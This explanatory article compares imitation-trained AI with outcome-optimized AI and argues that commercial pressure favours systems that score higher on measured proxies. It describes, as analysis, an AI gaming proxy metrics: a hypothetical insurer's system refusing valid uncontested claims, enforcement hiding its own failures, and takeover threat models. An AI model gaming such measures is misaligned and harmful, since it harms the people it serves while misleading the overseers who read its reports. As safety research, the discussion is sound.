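# The competitive disadvantage of imitation-based AI against outcome-optimized AI

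## What is the argument?

An imitation-based artificial intelligence (AI) system gets its behaviour mainly from learning to predict or copy what people write and do. An outcome-optimized system learns by trial and error to raise a measured result, whatever actions achieve it. Developers score each attempt and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. According to one argument in AI safety, firms and governments will tend to pick outcome-optimized systems because they score better on measured results, so imitation-based systems will be used less, even for work where copying people would have served everyone better.

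### Two ways of training

Many AI systems learn by imitating people. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that few researchers work explicitly on "imitation learning", yet object-recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators and transcription systems copy human transcribers. A large language model also begins by imitation, learning to predict the next piece of a text that somebody wrote.

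The probability that a system takes action a in situation x is written π(a | x). Imitation training uses a set of situations, each paired with the action a person took, and minimises the average of −log π(a | x) over those pairs. The penalty grows as the probability given to the person's actual choice falls. The penalty does not depend on what happened afterwards. If an experienced insurance adjuster paid a doubtful claim, the system scores well by predicting payment, whether or not payment was wise.

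Outcome training mostly takes the form of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when a higher score follows them. It maximises the average of r(x, a), where a is the action the system picks and r is a number that somebody can record for an outcome such as a passed software test, a sale or a closed file. The calculation doesn't include what a person would have done, so training can favour an action that no adjuster has ever taken if it raises the score. Training on user ratings, such as approving clicks, is also outcome training, with the rating as the outcome. Most commercial language models mix imitation and RL, so imitation and outcome training are best read as the ends of a range.

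### Goals that resist measurement

The difference matters mainly because the recorded number often isn't what people want. Christiano illustrates this in *What failure looks like* (2019) with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. Someone could try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of him and use it to search for whatever would persuade him. These methods are powerful for any goal that people can measure easily over a short time.

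Now suppose the aim is to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, that is, whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. The evidence arrives only years later, if at all, and is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Christiano concludes that trial and error cannot work here. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Data is still useful, but only if the helper already understands how to learn from it.

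Helping Bob is a hard-to-measure goal, meaning that nobody can quickly and easily measure whether it has succeeded. Christiano lists several others and pairs each with a measurable counterpart. Preventing crime is paired with reducing reported crime, and helping someone live a good life with raising the satisfaction they report. The measurable counterpart is a proxy, a quantity that people use in place of the goal itself. Proxies are often quite good. Reported crime falls when the police prevent crimes, but it also falls when victims give up on reporting them, and the harder anyone searches for ways to lower the figure, the more likely they are to find the second way. Christiano expects law enforcement optimized like this to end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

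Christiano acknowledges that human institutions already favour goals they can measure. He claims that machine learning widens the gap between these goals and ones that are harder to measure, because it can try a huge number of strategies. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a sceptical reply, restates the argument as one about uneven progress, in which special-purpose AI pushes easy-to-measure goals well past the point where they still track what people want.

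Having human judges grade the work, an obvious fix, helps less than one might hope. In a later addition to his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen notes that good ratings of language-model output are very hard to get. Raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong, or that is beyond their own knowledge, so their grades become another proxy for quality.

Imitation seems to avoid the need to measure success. People pursue some hard-to-measure goals well. A good friend helps someone think, and a good insurance adjuster deals fairly with a claimant who has lost half the paperwork. Nobody can reliably score how well they do this, but their actions can be recorded. A system could therefore copy those actions without its developers having to define success.

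Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives a reason to think that such copying could capture more than surface habits. He argues that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that it shapes people's judgments without their having conscious access to it. A model that accurately predicts those judgments must in effect contain the knowledge. He thinks imitators could even overtake the people they learn from. For example, a language model trained on human observations of astronomical events might recover cycles in them, and so predict better than the observers. But he found little evidence of this, partly because many benchmarks treat human labels as the right answer and so can't show when a machine has done better than the labellers. It seems safer to claim only that an imitator does about as well as the people it copied, and that it picks up their haste and prejudices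 along with their fairness.

Copying behaviour is useful for this purpose only if the imitator also learns the aims behind it, and researchers disagree about whether it would. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover something like the planning that produced them. The worry is that it could do this and still get the aims wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this and several related arguments that advanced imitators pose an extinction risk. Their topic is catastrophe, though, and an imitator that is safe in their sense could still be a mediocre adviser to Bob.

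### The four steps

A hypothetical insurer that handles a million claims a year is choosing between two AI systems. One learned to imitate experienced adjusters from their files, including cases where they phoned a claimant about a missing receipt instead of rejecting the claim. The other learned by trial and error to lower the cost per closed claim, and its cost per claim is $2 lower, which saves $2 million a year. Part of that saving comes from reading claims faster and sending fewer duplicate requests, but part comes from refusing valid claims that few people contest. No manager asked for these refusals, but training made them more frequent because an uncontested refusal closes a claim at almost no cost. The two kinds of saving look the same in the insurer's accounts.

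The argument has four steps:

1. Imitation can serve hard-to-measure goals about as well as people do.
2. Outcome training scores higher on what is measured.
3. Buyers choose by what is measured.
4. These choices add up, so imitation loses ground even if step 1 is true.

Step 1 concedes an advantage to imitation, which is why the conclusion is troubling. If copied adjusters were no fairer to claimants than the cost-cutting system, there would be little reason to regret losing them. Step 2 nearly follows from the definitions, since one system is trained for the score and the other isn't, but trial and error can fail to find the better actions or be too expensive to run.

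Step 3 is a claim about people. The insurer's managers may be decent, and they might well be appalled if they saw the wrongful refusals. But they get a report on cost per claim and no report on valid claims refused, because compiling one would mean paying skilled adjusters to reopen thousands of files.

In step 4, an insurer that saves $2 a claim can cut its premiums, and competitors that keep the imitation-based system must then accept thinner margins or lose customers. The pressure on them depends on how large $2 is relative to the margin on a policy. Christiano describes a similar process for a whole society, in which human reasoning grows weaker relative to reasoning "honed by trial-and-error". Some states may slow this process down, he writes, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

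Let m be a system's measured result and u the value of everything else that matters about its work, both in dollars per claim, with subscripts I for the imitation-based system and O for the outcome-optimized one. The buyer in step 3 picks the outcome-optimized system whenever m_O > m_I, regardless of u, so making the imitation-based system even fairer to claimants would win it no more sales. The switch does harm on balance only when u_I − u_O is larger than m_O − m_I. If the whole $2 had come from quicker reading, no claimant would be worse off and the insurer would have bought the better product. The four steps, if they hold, show that imitation loses ground. Whether the world is worse for it depends on how much of the measured advantage comes from doing worse on things that nobody measures.

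*What failure looks like* contrasts human reasoning with optimization by trial and error, and never mentions imitation. The four-step argument extends this contrast by grouping copies of human reasoning with human reasoning itself. The extension seems fair, except that a copied adjuster costs far less than a human one. Imitation-based AI would therefore probably do very well against people, though it still loses to a rival that costs $2 less than it does.

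Christiano also allows for a long period in which people notice the trouble and patch it by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. For instance, the insurer could audit a sample of refusals and count each wrongful one as a cost. He expects the patching to eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and to need its own trial and error, again in pursuit of something measurable, but he doesn't estimate when. His essay describes how things might go, and he does not measure how strong the pressure is.

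### Related arguments

Gwern reached a similar conclusion in answering a proposal to keep AI safe by building only "Tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to act on it, as a route-finding app does. He argued that "Agent AIs", which act on their own, would outcompete them for two reasons. First, agents are worth more economically because they don't have to wait for a human. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the software can more than double the firm's speed. Second, he argued that agents become more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. He also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can learn not to act in those cases.

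The only part of this argument that carries over to imitation is Gwern's complaint about the target of training. Users want a result, he writes, and "everything else is a surrogate or irrelevant loss function" (a loss function is the quantity that training minimises). The slow human overseer is not a particular handicap of imitation, because an imitation-based system can act on its own. The copied adjuster issues payments without waiting for anyone's signature, and Gwern himself remarks on how well GPT-3, an early language model, could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text.

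Gwern's best example is YouTube, which switched its recommendations from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk he quotes, the project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from accounting for a recommendation's later effects, and the speaker said the company could now "lead the users toward a different state". Whether users were better off in that state is the kind of question Christiano had in mind.

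The two writers disagree about which quantity is the proxy. Gwern treats predicting what people do as the proxy and the outcome as the real goal, which fits his examples of finding a particular photo, arriving at a destination and making money on a trade. In Bob's case, the measurable outcome, his vote, is itself the proxy. Gwern's reasoning doesn't help much in deciding which system serves Bob better, but the commercial pressure he describes would operate anyway, because it only requires a buyer who judges systems by a measured number.

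*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the economic half of Gwern's case more bluntly, arguing that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Gwern grants that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, though he expects the pressure to remain. He also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win out economically.

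*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build a system in a given way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

Imitation may well take fewer resources to train than RL. Hubinger notes that RL in complicated settings is resource-intensive because the system has to generate its own experience during training and learns little from each attempt. He adds that this advantage of imitation doesn't matter if language modelling alone cannot produce anything powerful, which he regarded in 2020 as an open question.

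He judged that imitating human language would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He examined a version called imitative amplification, which trains a model to copy a person who can consult the model, then repeats the process so that the combination of person and model being copied keeps improving. The final model's performance depends on whether people can always break hard tasks into easier ones. The method falls short on any problems that need flashes of insight that no team of consulting people can reproduce.

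The four-step argument is about performance, but the insurer example also shows why imitation may remain at a disadvantage even if it costs less to train. Developers pay for training once, while the insurer saves $2 on every claim by using the outcome-optimized system, or $2 million a year. If that system cost $6 million more to train, the insurer would recover the difference in three years, and ten such insurers sharing the cost would recover it in under four months.

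That $2 is the competitive gap, the advantage in measured results that a buyer gives up by choosing the imitation-based system. It differs from the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a system that does what people intend, compared with the best alternative. The two are equal only if imitation is the cheapest way to get a system that pays valid claims. If the insurer could get the same fairness for less, say by training on cost while auditing refusals, the alignment tax would shrink but the competitive gap would still be $2.

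## Why would outcome training beat imitation?

The insurer's $2 was an assumption, but researchers have proposed at least four reasons to expect some such gap in real cases. One follows almost directly from the two training objectives, which are written out below for work that takes several steps, as most insurance claims do.

### The two objectives

Suppose that a claim takes T steps. At each step the system faces a situation x, takes an action a and earns a reward r, which may be zero until the file closes. Write h(a | x) for the probability that the insurer's adjusters take action a in situation x, and π(a | x) for the system's own probability, as before. The two kinds of training then look for different things:

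- Imitation chooses π to minimise E_h[−log π(a | x)].
- Outcome training chooses π to maximise J(π) = E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

E means an average, and the subscript shows whose behaviour produces the cases being averaged. Imitation training therefore averages over the situations the adjusters got into, while outcome training averages over the situations the system's own actions lead to.

The imitation objective contains no rewards, so it gives every habit the same weight. If half of the adjusters open a letter with "Dear" and half with "Hello", and half pay a certain kind of claim while half refuse it, the imitator is penalized as much for misjudging the greeting as for misjudging the payment decision, although only the payment decision affects any money. Outcome training will reliably preserve an adjuster's patience with a confused claimant only if that patience raises the total reward.

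The imitation penalty is H(h) + KL(h ‖ π). The first term measures how unpredictable the adjusters are, and training can't reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities are from theirs, and it reaches zero only when π equals h. Perfect imitation training therefore produces a copy of the adjusters, with expected reward J(h). Perfect outcome training produces the policy with the highest expected reward, which is at least J(h) because behaving exactly like the adjusters is one of the options. The two rewards are equal only if no policy does better than the adjusters by the chosen measure.

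Real outcome training often falls short of this ideal. If a system starts by guessing and must get fifty two-way choices right before it receives any reward, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and learn nothing from the rest. Developers usually avoid this problem by starting with a system trained by imitation, which already makes most of the choices sensibly.

Some people who worry about powerful AI also favour imitation because it holds a system to human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that a system that took control and let everyone die would be imitating humans very poorly, so better imitation training should make such behaviour less likely. Most of the objections they answer involve a goal-seeking part of the imitator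 taking control of the rest. They reply that such a part would have little reason to form beliefs about its effects on the outside world, and that training would tend to remove it gradually, though they are less sure of the second point because it depends on how developers build future systems. They want regulators to restrict a different kind of system, long-term planning agents trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". If they are right, a buyer or a government has a reason unrelated to fairness to claimants for giving up some measured performance.

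### The level of the people copied

A model trained to imitate average adjusters should perform like an average adjuster, and if nobody has done the work, the model has nothing to imitate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a world where no human has ever played Go. Imitation would be a hopeless way to make a Go program there, but AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, would play as well as it does in our world.

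However, an imitator can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that a model trained on the games of chess players can play better than any of them, because their individual mistakes average out. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six different blunders. An imitator that draws its moves from these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the move it rates as most likely, it finds the best one every time, since each blunder has only a 10% share. Always choosing the most likely move departs slightly from the imitation objective, but it needs no reward and no extra training.

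This only works when people err in different directions. If 60% of the players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely move, and the model will now make it every time. At the insurer, slips from tiredness or a misread date would mostly disappear, because different adjusters make them on different files. A prejudice that most of the adjusters share would get worse. A brilliant way of handling some kind of claim that only one adjuster in a hundred has discovered would disappear too, because frequency alone can't distinguish it from a slip.

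An imitator can also run much faster than a person and in any number of copies. Like its low cost, these are advantages over human adjusters but not over an outcome-optimized system, which runs on the same kind of computer. Cole Wyeth, who has proposed a way of building safe AI that relies on imitation, accepts this. He would consider a faithful copy of a human researcher, sped up tenfold, a very promising path if somebody could make one. But he expects that the smartest models could probably run just as fast and be smarter, and he calls the resulting alignment tax substantial.

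Averaging lifts an imitator from its teachers' typical performance towards the best of what they commonly do, which could be a large improvement in a field full of careless people. But it gives the imitator no way to find an action that its teachers never take, so their behavior still limits how well it can perform.

### Detail that the task does not need

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised a different problem in a 2019 exchange with Michael Cohen, who later wrote the safety paper with Hutter. An outcome-seeking system can model people as coarsely as its task allows, but an imitator has to model them in full, whatever the task, because its training penalises every failure to predict them. Dai mentioned error tendencies caused by quirks of human physiology, and decisions swayed by a picture that happens to trigger an old memory. Modelling all this takes data and computing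 power. He thought most tasks people might want an advanced AI for would not require such detail, so the imitator would be uncompetitive on them.

Cohen answered that the outcome-seeker also has a lot to model. It must understand the world, which includes people, while an imitator must understand people, who have their own models of the world. On the face of it, he thought the two tasks were about equally difficult. The imitator's task is even easier in one respect, because it only has to predict what people do in situations they actually meet, whereas a planner must also predict the consequences of all the actions it considers and rejects. He expected an imperfect imitator to lose the quirks first. The task shapes most of what a person does at work, so the behaviour that matters for the task also matters most for prediction. He granted that some waste would remain but thought it would be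 small.

Evidence from video games seemed to support Dai, who observed that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer games before imitation had. Cohen attributed this to self-play. An agent that plays against copies of itself already has a model of the other players, but it loses this advantage when the others are unlike it or are in a different position.

Cohen conceded, though, that RL takes far less data than imitation for chess, which needs no model of people. For driving, which needs a rough model of other road users, he thought RL's advantage was smaller but still there. He also agreed that an ideal outcome-seeker would do much better than his proposed imitator at an arbitrary task. Dai's example was phishing, or tricking someone into giving away something such as a password. The outcome-seeker models its target directly and can try out messages on that model, whereas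 the imitator models a human trainer who is modelling the target.

Cohen was defending a narrower claim, that a careful team with more computing power might get imitators to do useful work at human level before a reckless team could build an outcome-seeker able to take over the world. Dai objected that the builders of outcome-seekers could start earlier on jobs that need no detailed model of people, and spend the earnings on more computers. Cohen called this a good point. An advantage in those jobs could then help outcome-seekers take the lead in other kinds of work.

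Language models have since weakened Dai's point. Their developers have already built a very detailed model of how people write, and they usually begin outcome training from that same model. Both of the insurer's systems would therefore involve most of the same work of modeling people. Imitation's remaining disadvantage is probably modest in claims handling, where understanding people is much of the job, and much larger in work like chess.

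### Small errors that grow

An imitator learns from situations that people got into, but its own mistakes can lead to situations that they rarely faced. Suppose an AI trained to imitate claims adjusters asks a claimant for the wrong form and gets a puzzled letter back. The old files contain few letters like it because experienced adjusters rarely asked for the wrong form. The imitator therefore has few examples of how to respond and is more likely to make another mistake. An outcome-trained system will have made similar mistakes during training, and its score depended on how well it recovered from them.

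*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitator can do than the people it imitates. Let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from what people do at any one step, measured in the kinds of situations people get into, and let the loss at each step be at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected total loss then exceeds the people's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the imitator has T chances to make a mistake, and the other because a single mistake can spoil every later step.

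For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit on the expected loss is 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. If the imitator could recover at once from every slip, the expected loss would be only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so an inability to recover can make the loss up to a hundred times larger. At 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the limit is 1,000, which is the maximum possible loss, so it doesn't rule out any level of loss.

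The formula describes a worst case and somewhat overstates it. Even if the first slip ruined every later step, the imitator would have a 90.5% chance of completing 100 steps without a slip, and its expected cost would be about 4.9.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the extra penalty for long tasks can vanish when training uses the log loss, which is the −log π penalty in the imitation objective. The older calculation treats the error rate per step, ε, as given, but ε depends on how much data the imitator learns from, and a longer record contains more examples of the same people applying the same habits. The log loss also adds up over the steps, so minimising it fits the probability of the whole record. With a fixed number of records, the chance that the imitator departs from what people would do at any point in a task can therefore stay roughly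 constant as tasks get longer. If that chance is 10%, the error rate per step is about 0.001 in tasks of 100 steps and about 0.0001 in tasks of 1,000. If the whole job is worth a fixed amount, such as one claim settled correctly, the expected loss is at most 10% of that amount at either length.

This result holds only if the model can represent what the people do and the total at stake doesn't grow with the number of steps. If every step carries its own reward, a longer task still puts more at risk. The assumptions may also fail if adjusters respond to something the files leave out, such as a claimant's tone of voice on the phone. But these are problems of data and method that an insurer could work on, for instance by recording the calls. They don't show that imitation must fall further behind as tasks get longer.

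### Copying knowledge and copying learning

People also get better at their work, and an imitator may copy their skill without copying how they improve. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that language models are good at imitating a person both as they are today and as they would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. He does not think the models can imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a field that nobody has yet developed.

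Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean that a system permanently changes its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as it goes along, and that each new idea can build on the last. This is more demanding than remembering new facts. AlphaZero does it over a million games, and a person does it over twenty years of a career. Byrnes remarks that no system of notes handed to a 15-year-old could replace the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

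Byrnes's main example is an imitator that watches a deep Q network, an early reinforcement learning program for Atari games, learn to play Breakout from a random start. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play on. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it was far better than anything it had watched. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would, because it could search through all possible programs and find the Q network itself. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is limited to a much narrower range of programs. With its own weights fixed, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of successive changes to the Q network's weights. Developers could run those changes directly, but then they would be doing reinforcement learning.

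Byrnes had proposed a sharper test in a 2025 exchange with Wyeth. AlphaZero would train at chess until it reached an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. A transformer would be shown how AlphaZero played at every stage of that training. The transformer would then be frozen and asked to extrapolate the improvement to 3500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in every 300 games. Byrnes felt very strongly that the transformer would fail.

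Wyeth at first agreed that the claim was certainly false. When he realised that Byrnes meant to include future imitators, he said that imitation would work if the imitator had the same chess simulator to practise on and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have. He argued that because people learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a person must learn too. He admitted that nobody knows how to build such an imitator, but he saw no reason why the obstacles should be worse for imitation than for any other approach to continual learning.

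Gwern suggested how a language model might do it. The model would write out a position with an estimate of how good each move is, then write out the positions that might follow and use these to correct its estimates. Training on the corrected estimates would make it a slightly better player, and it could repeat the process indefinitely. He thought this would probably be much less efficient than AlphaZero but would work in principle. Byrnes found little to disagree with, because the weights change in Gwern's version. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. The improvement beyond 2500 comes from looking ahead and finding out who wins, which provides information that no record of weaker play contains.

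Adding a learning rule of this kind also creates a problem for anyone who chose imitation because it was safe. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man program that imitates people who were all very nice to the ghosts. If its developers then let it keep improving by RL on the score, it will quickly stop being nice to the ghosts. The argument that imitators are safe wouldn't cover this program, since only part of its behaviour still comes from imitation. Wyeth wants to avoid this with a system that learns only by imitation, over much longer stretches of human activity. Nobody has built one, so the disagreement remains open.

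Several replies to *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* accept the limit but attribute it to the transformer architecture. One points out that a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, which restricts how many successive learning steps it can carry out in a single pass, however long its input. This restriction applies whether the model was trained by imitation or by RL. Another reply objects that a model can get round it by writing notes to itself and reading them back. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model that has never seen any linear algebra is given a textbook on the subject. Each sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of another, and he predicts that the model would never understand enough of these ideas at once to make progress, whatever notes it took. He says that nobody has tried this.

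The experimental evidence is thin on both sides. Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of RL programs and reported that the transformers picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes suspects that they only picked up what the programs had learned. He suggests cutting off the history well before the program has finished improving and checking whether the transformer overtakes it, but he has not found a paper reporting such a result. One reader reported a small success of roughly this kind. He trained a recurrent network, rather than a transformer, to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it kept learning up to the 100th. This suggests that copying a simple learning process is possible, though a slot-machine problem is much simpler than inventing a branch of mathematics.

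If the limit does belong to frozen transformers, it matters less for the competitive gap than it seems, because an insurer that buys two frozen systems gets no further learning of this kind from either. The outcome-optimized system did its exploring during training, and the training objectives alone already predict the advantage over human practice that it gained there. Continual learning would become a separate cause of the gap if developers began selling systems that keep changing their weights on the job in response to results.

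An insurer can update an imitation-based system by retraining it on recent files. If a new type of battery starts causing house fires, for example, the system can learn to assess the damage once human adjusters have worked out how. But after the system has replaced most of the adjusters, the recent files contain mainly its own decisions, so it has few human decisions to learn from. An outcome-optimized system can keep learning because it needs only closed claims and their costs, which the insurer still collects.

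### Which causes survive

Compounding error is the weakest of the four explanations, since better data and the right loss can remove most of it. Having to model people in needless detail is a disadvantage mainly in work that has little to do with people. Byrnes's point about learning is plausible for current designs, but it can't explain much of a gap between two systems with frozen weights.

The limit set by human behaviour is the one that holds in general, because averaging human behaviour, running faster and running more copies don't help an imitator find actions that people don't take. The size of the resulting gap depends on how far people fall short of the best possible performance. In chess they fell far short because they couldn't see the better moves.

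An outcome-trained system could outperform the insurer's adjusters partly because they could not read a file in half a second, and partly because they chose not to refuse valid claims even when the claimant would not have contested the refusal. Through trial and error, the system may learn to refuse such claims much more easily than it learns to read faster, since refusing a claim takes no skill.

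## What do direct comparisons show?

Several research groups have compared imitation and outcome training on the same task, mostly in games and driving simulators, where they could run thousands of tests and agree on what counted as success. Outcome training performed much better on some tasks, but on others it produced systems that worked poorly with human-like partners.

### Go and mathematics

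The cleanest comparison comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained the same kind of neural network in two ways. One version learned to predict expert players' moves from records of their games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, making random moves at first.

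At each turn, AlphaGo Zero searched ahead through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to favour the same moves as the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle ran for three days and 4.9 million games.

The human-trained network picked the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions, more than any earlier program, and it predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against an earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

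Both versions used search during play, so the human-trained one wasn't a pure imitator. It used its network to pick out moves that people might make, and search to find which of those led to a win. After a later and longer training run, AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search, so a pure imitator would probably have done even worse against AlphaGo Zero than the human-trained version did.

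AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Copying human games would not have produced those variations. Yet the program was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

Starting from human play doesn't seem to have helped in the long run either. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating experts and had some hand-designed features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. The programs differed in both their features and their starting points, so it's unclear whether the human games held Master back.

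Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. The rules of Go specify exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can practise millions of times without involving people and is always scored correctly. An insurer has no equivalent rules that specify how claimants will respond to its decisions.

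Mathematics has no opponent, as a game does, but a program can check a final answer automatically, which provides a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason by RL without first copying worked human solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, the reward came entirely from fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched the correct one or the code ran correctly, and whether the output followed a required format.

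R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so training did not push the model to keep it readable. To fix this, DeepSeek's developers went back to human-like examples for the full R1 model. They first trained it on thousands of samples of conversational reasoning, then used RL with an added reward for keeping to one language. A later stage of imitation, on about 800,000 selected samples, restored more general abilities such as writing.

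R1-Zero is a weaker test of outcome training than AlphaGo Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict human text. Researchers disagree about whether RL gave it new abilities or brought out ones it already had. A Go program can start with random moves because every game has a winner, but random text would almost never contain a correct proof. DeepSeek's experiment shows that outcome training can work without solutions to copy, at least when it starts from a model that imitates human text well.

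### Games that depend on other players

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) list chess, the video game Dota 2 and the board game Stratego among the games where self-play has produced superhuman players without human data. They explain that self-play is enough for strong play against any opponent when the game is zero-sum. Many real tasks are not zero-sum, because people also have to coordinate with each other.

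Diplomacy is a board game that requires such coordination. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders separately and revealing them at the same time. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that the designers made it impossible to win alone, so players must form alliances. In the "no-press" version the paper studies, players can't talk to one another and have to show their intentions through their moves.

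Successful Diplomacy programs at first relied on imitation. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games, then used it as the starting point for RL through self-play. Both the imitator and the RL version beat popular programs that followed hand-written rules.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned only through self-play, without human games. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single DORA agent did no better than average when playing among agents based on human data, while a single human-data agent playing among DORA agents lost by a wide margin.

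A likely reason is that Diplomacy allows many different sets of conventions, which work if all players share them. DORA learned conventions radically different from those in human games, and its copies shared them. The human-like neighbours in this test, which were programs trained on human games, presumably could not recognize DORA's offers of help. Real people might have adapted to DORA after a few rounds.

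The reversed result is unfavorable to imitators because their knowledge of human habits is useful only while the other players keep to those habits. In a market made up mostly of outcome-trained systems, an imitator might be the one that doesn't share the others' conventions. But one game is weak evidence for this, and systems from different companies might not share conventions as DORA's copies did.

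*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) brought human play back in with a KL penalty, a term in RL training that penalizes the system for moving away from a reference model, in this case one that imitates human players. Without the penalty, the agent plays in whatever way wins, while a very large penalty makes it copy people. Cornelisse and colleagues credit this line of work with producing agents that coordinate better with human partners.

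The 2022 work built on an experiment in which a search procedure with a penalty for straying from human play predicted human moves at least as well as a pure imitator and played substantially better. AlphaGo Zero, which had no such penalty, had been the stronger Go player but the worse predictor. People playing Diplomacy are also trying to win, so a program that looks for good moves close to human habits may well predict their moves better than one that only imitates them.

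*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in Overcooked, a purely cooperative video game set in a kitchen. It found that agents trained with a model of human partners cooperated better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves.

The better agents in both games were still trained on outcomes, but they used an imitation of people as a practice partner or a reference point. The insurer in the earlier example could likewise train a model on old correspondence to imitate its claimants. Its cost-cutting system could then try millions of refusals on these simulated claimants and learn which ones give up. The human data would make that system better at lowering costs, which would leave the real claimants worse off.

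Some agents coordinate with people without any human data. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone without a shared language who holds up fingers to show how many objects they want. The signal resembles its meaning, so a stranger can understand it. The researchers found that networks that process the features of actions and observations together were better at discovering such signals, and that the resulting agents coordinated with people. This should work best where the sensible convention is obvious from the task, and is less likely to help with arbitrary conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

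### Driving

A driving simulator can count collisions exactly, but a driver also has to fit in with other people. Lu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waymo, compared four kinds of training in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into ten-second segments and used a separate model to estimate how likely each one was to end in a collision or near miss. The reinforcement learning reward penalised only getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.

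All four methods did best when trained on the riskiest 10% of the segments. A segment counted as a failure if it had at least one collision or departure from the road.

| Training | Failures in the riskiest 1% of segments | Failures in all segments | Distance covered relative to the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
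| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL together | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination of imitation and RL had 38% fewer failures than the better imitator in the riskiest segments. Across all segments, that imitator did slightly better, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. RL alone was the worst of the four methods on ordinary driving. It swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one case it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

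The first imitator learned only from recordings, while the second also practiced driving in the simulator, where its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. This practice made it safer without any reward for safety, which supports the view that better methods can remove much of the compounding error discussed earlier.

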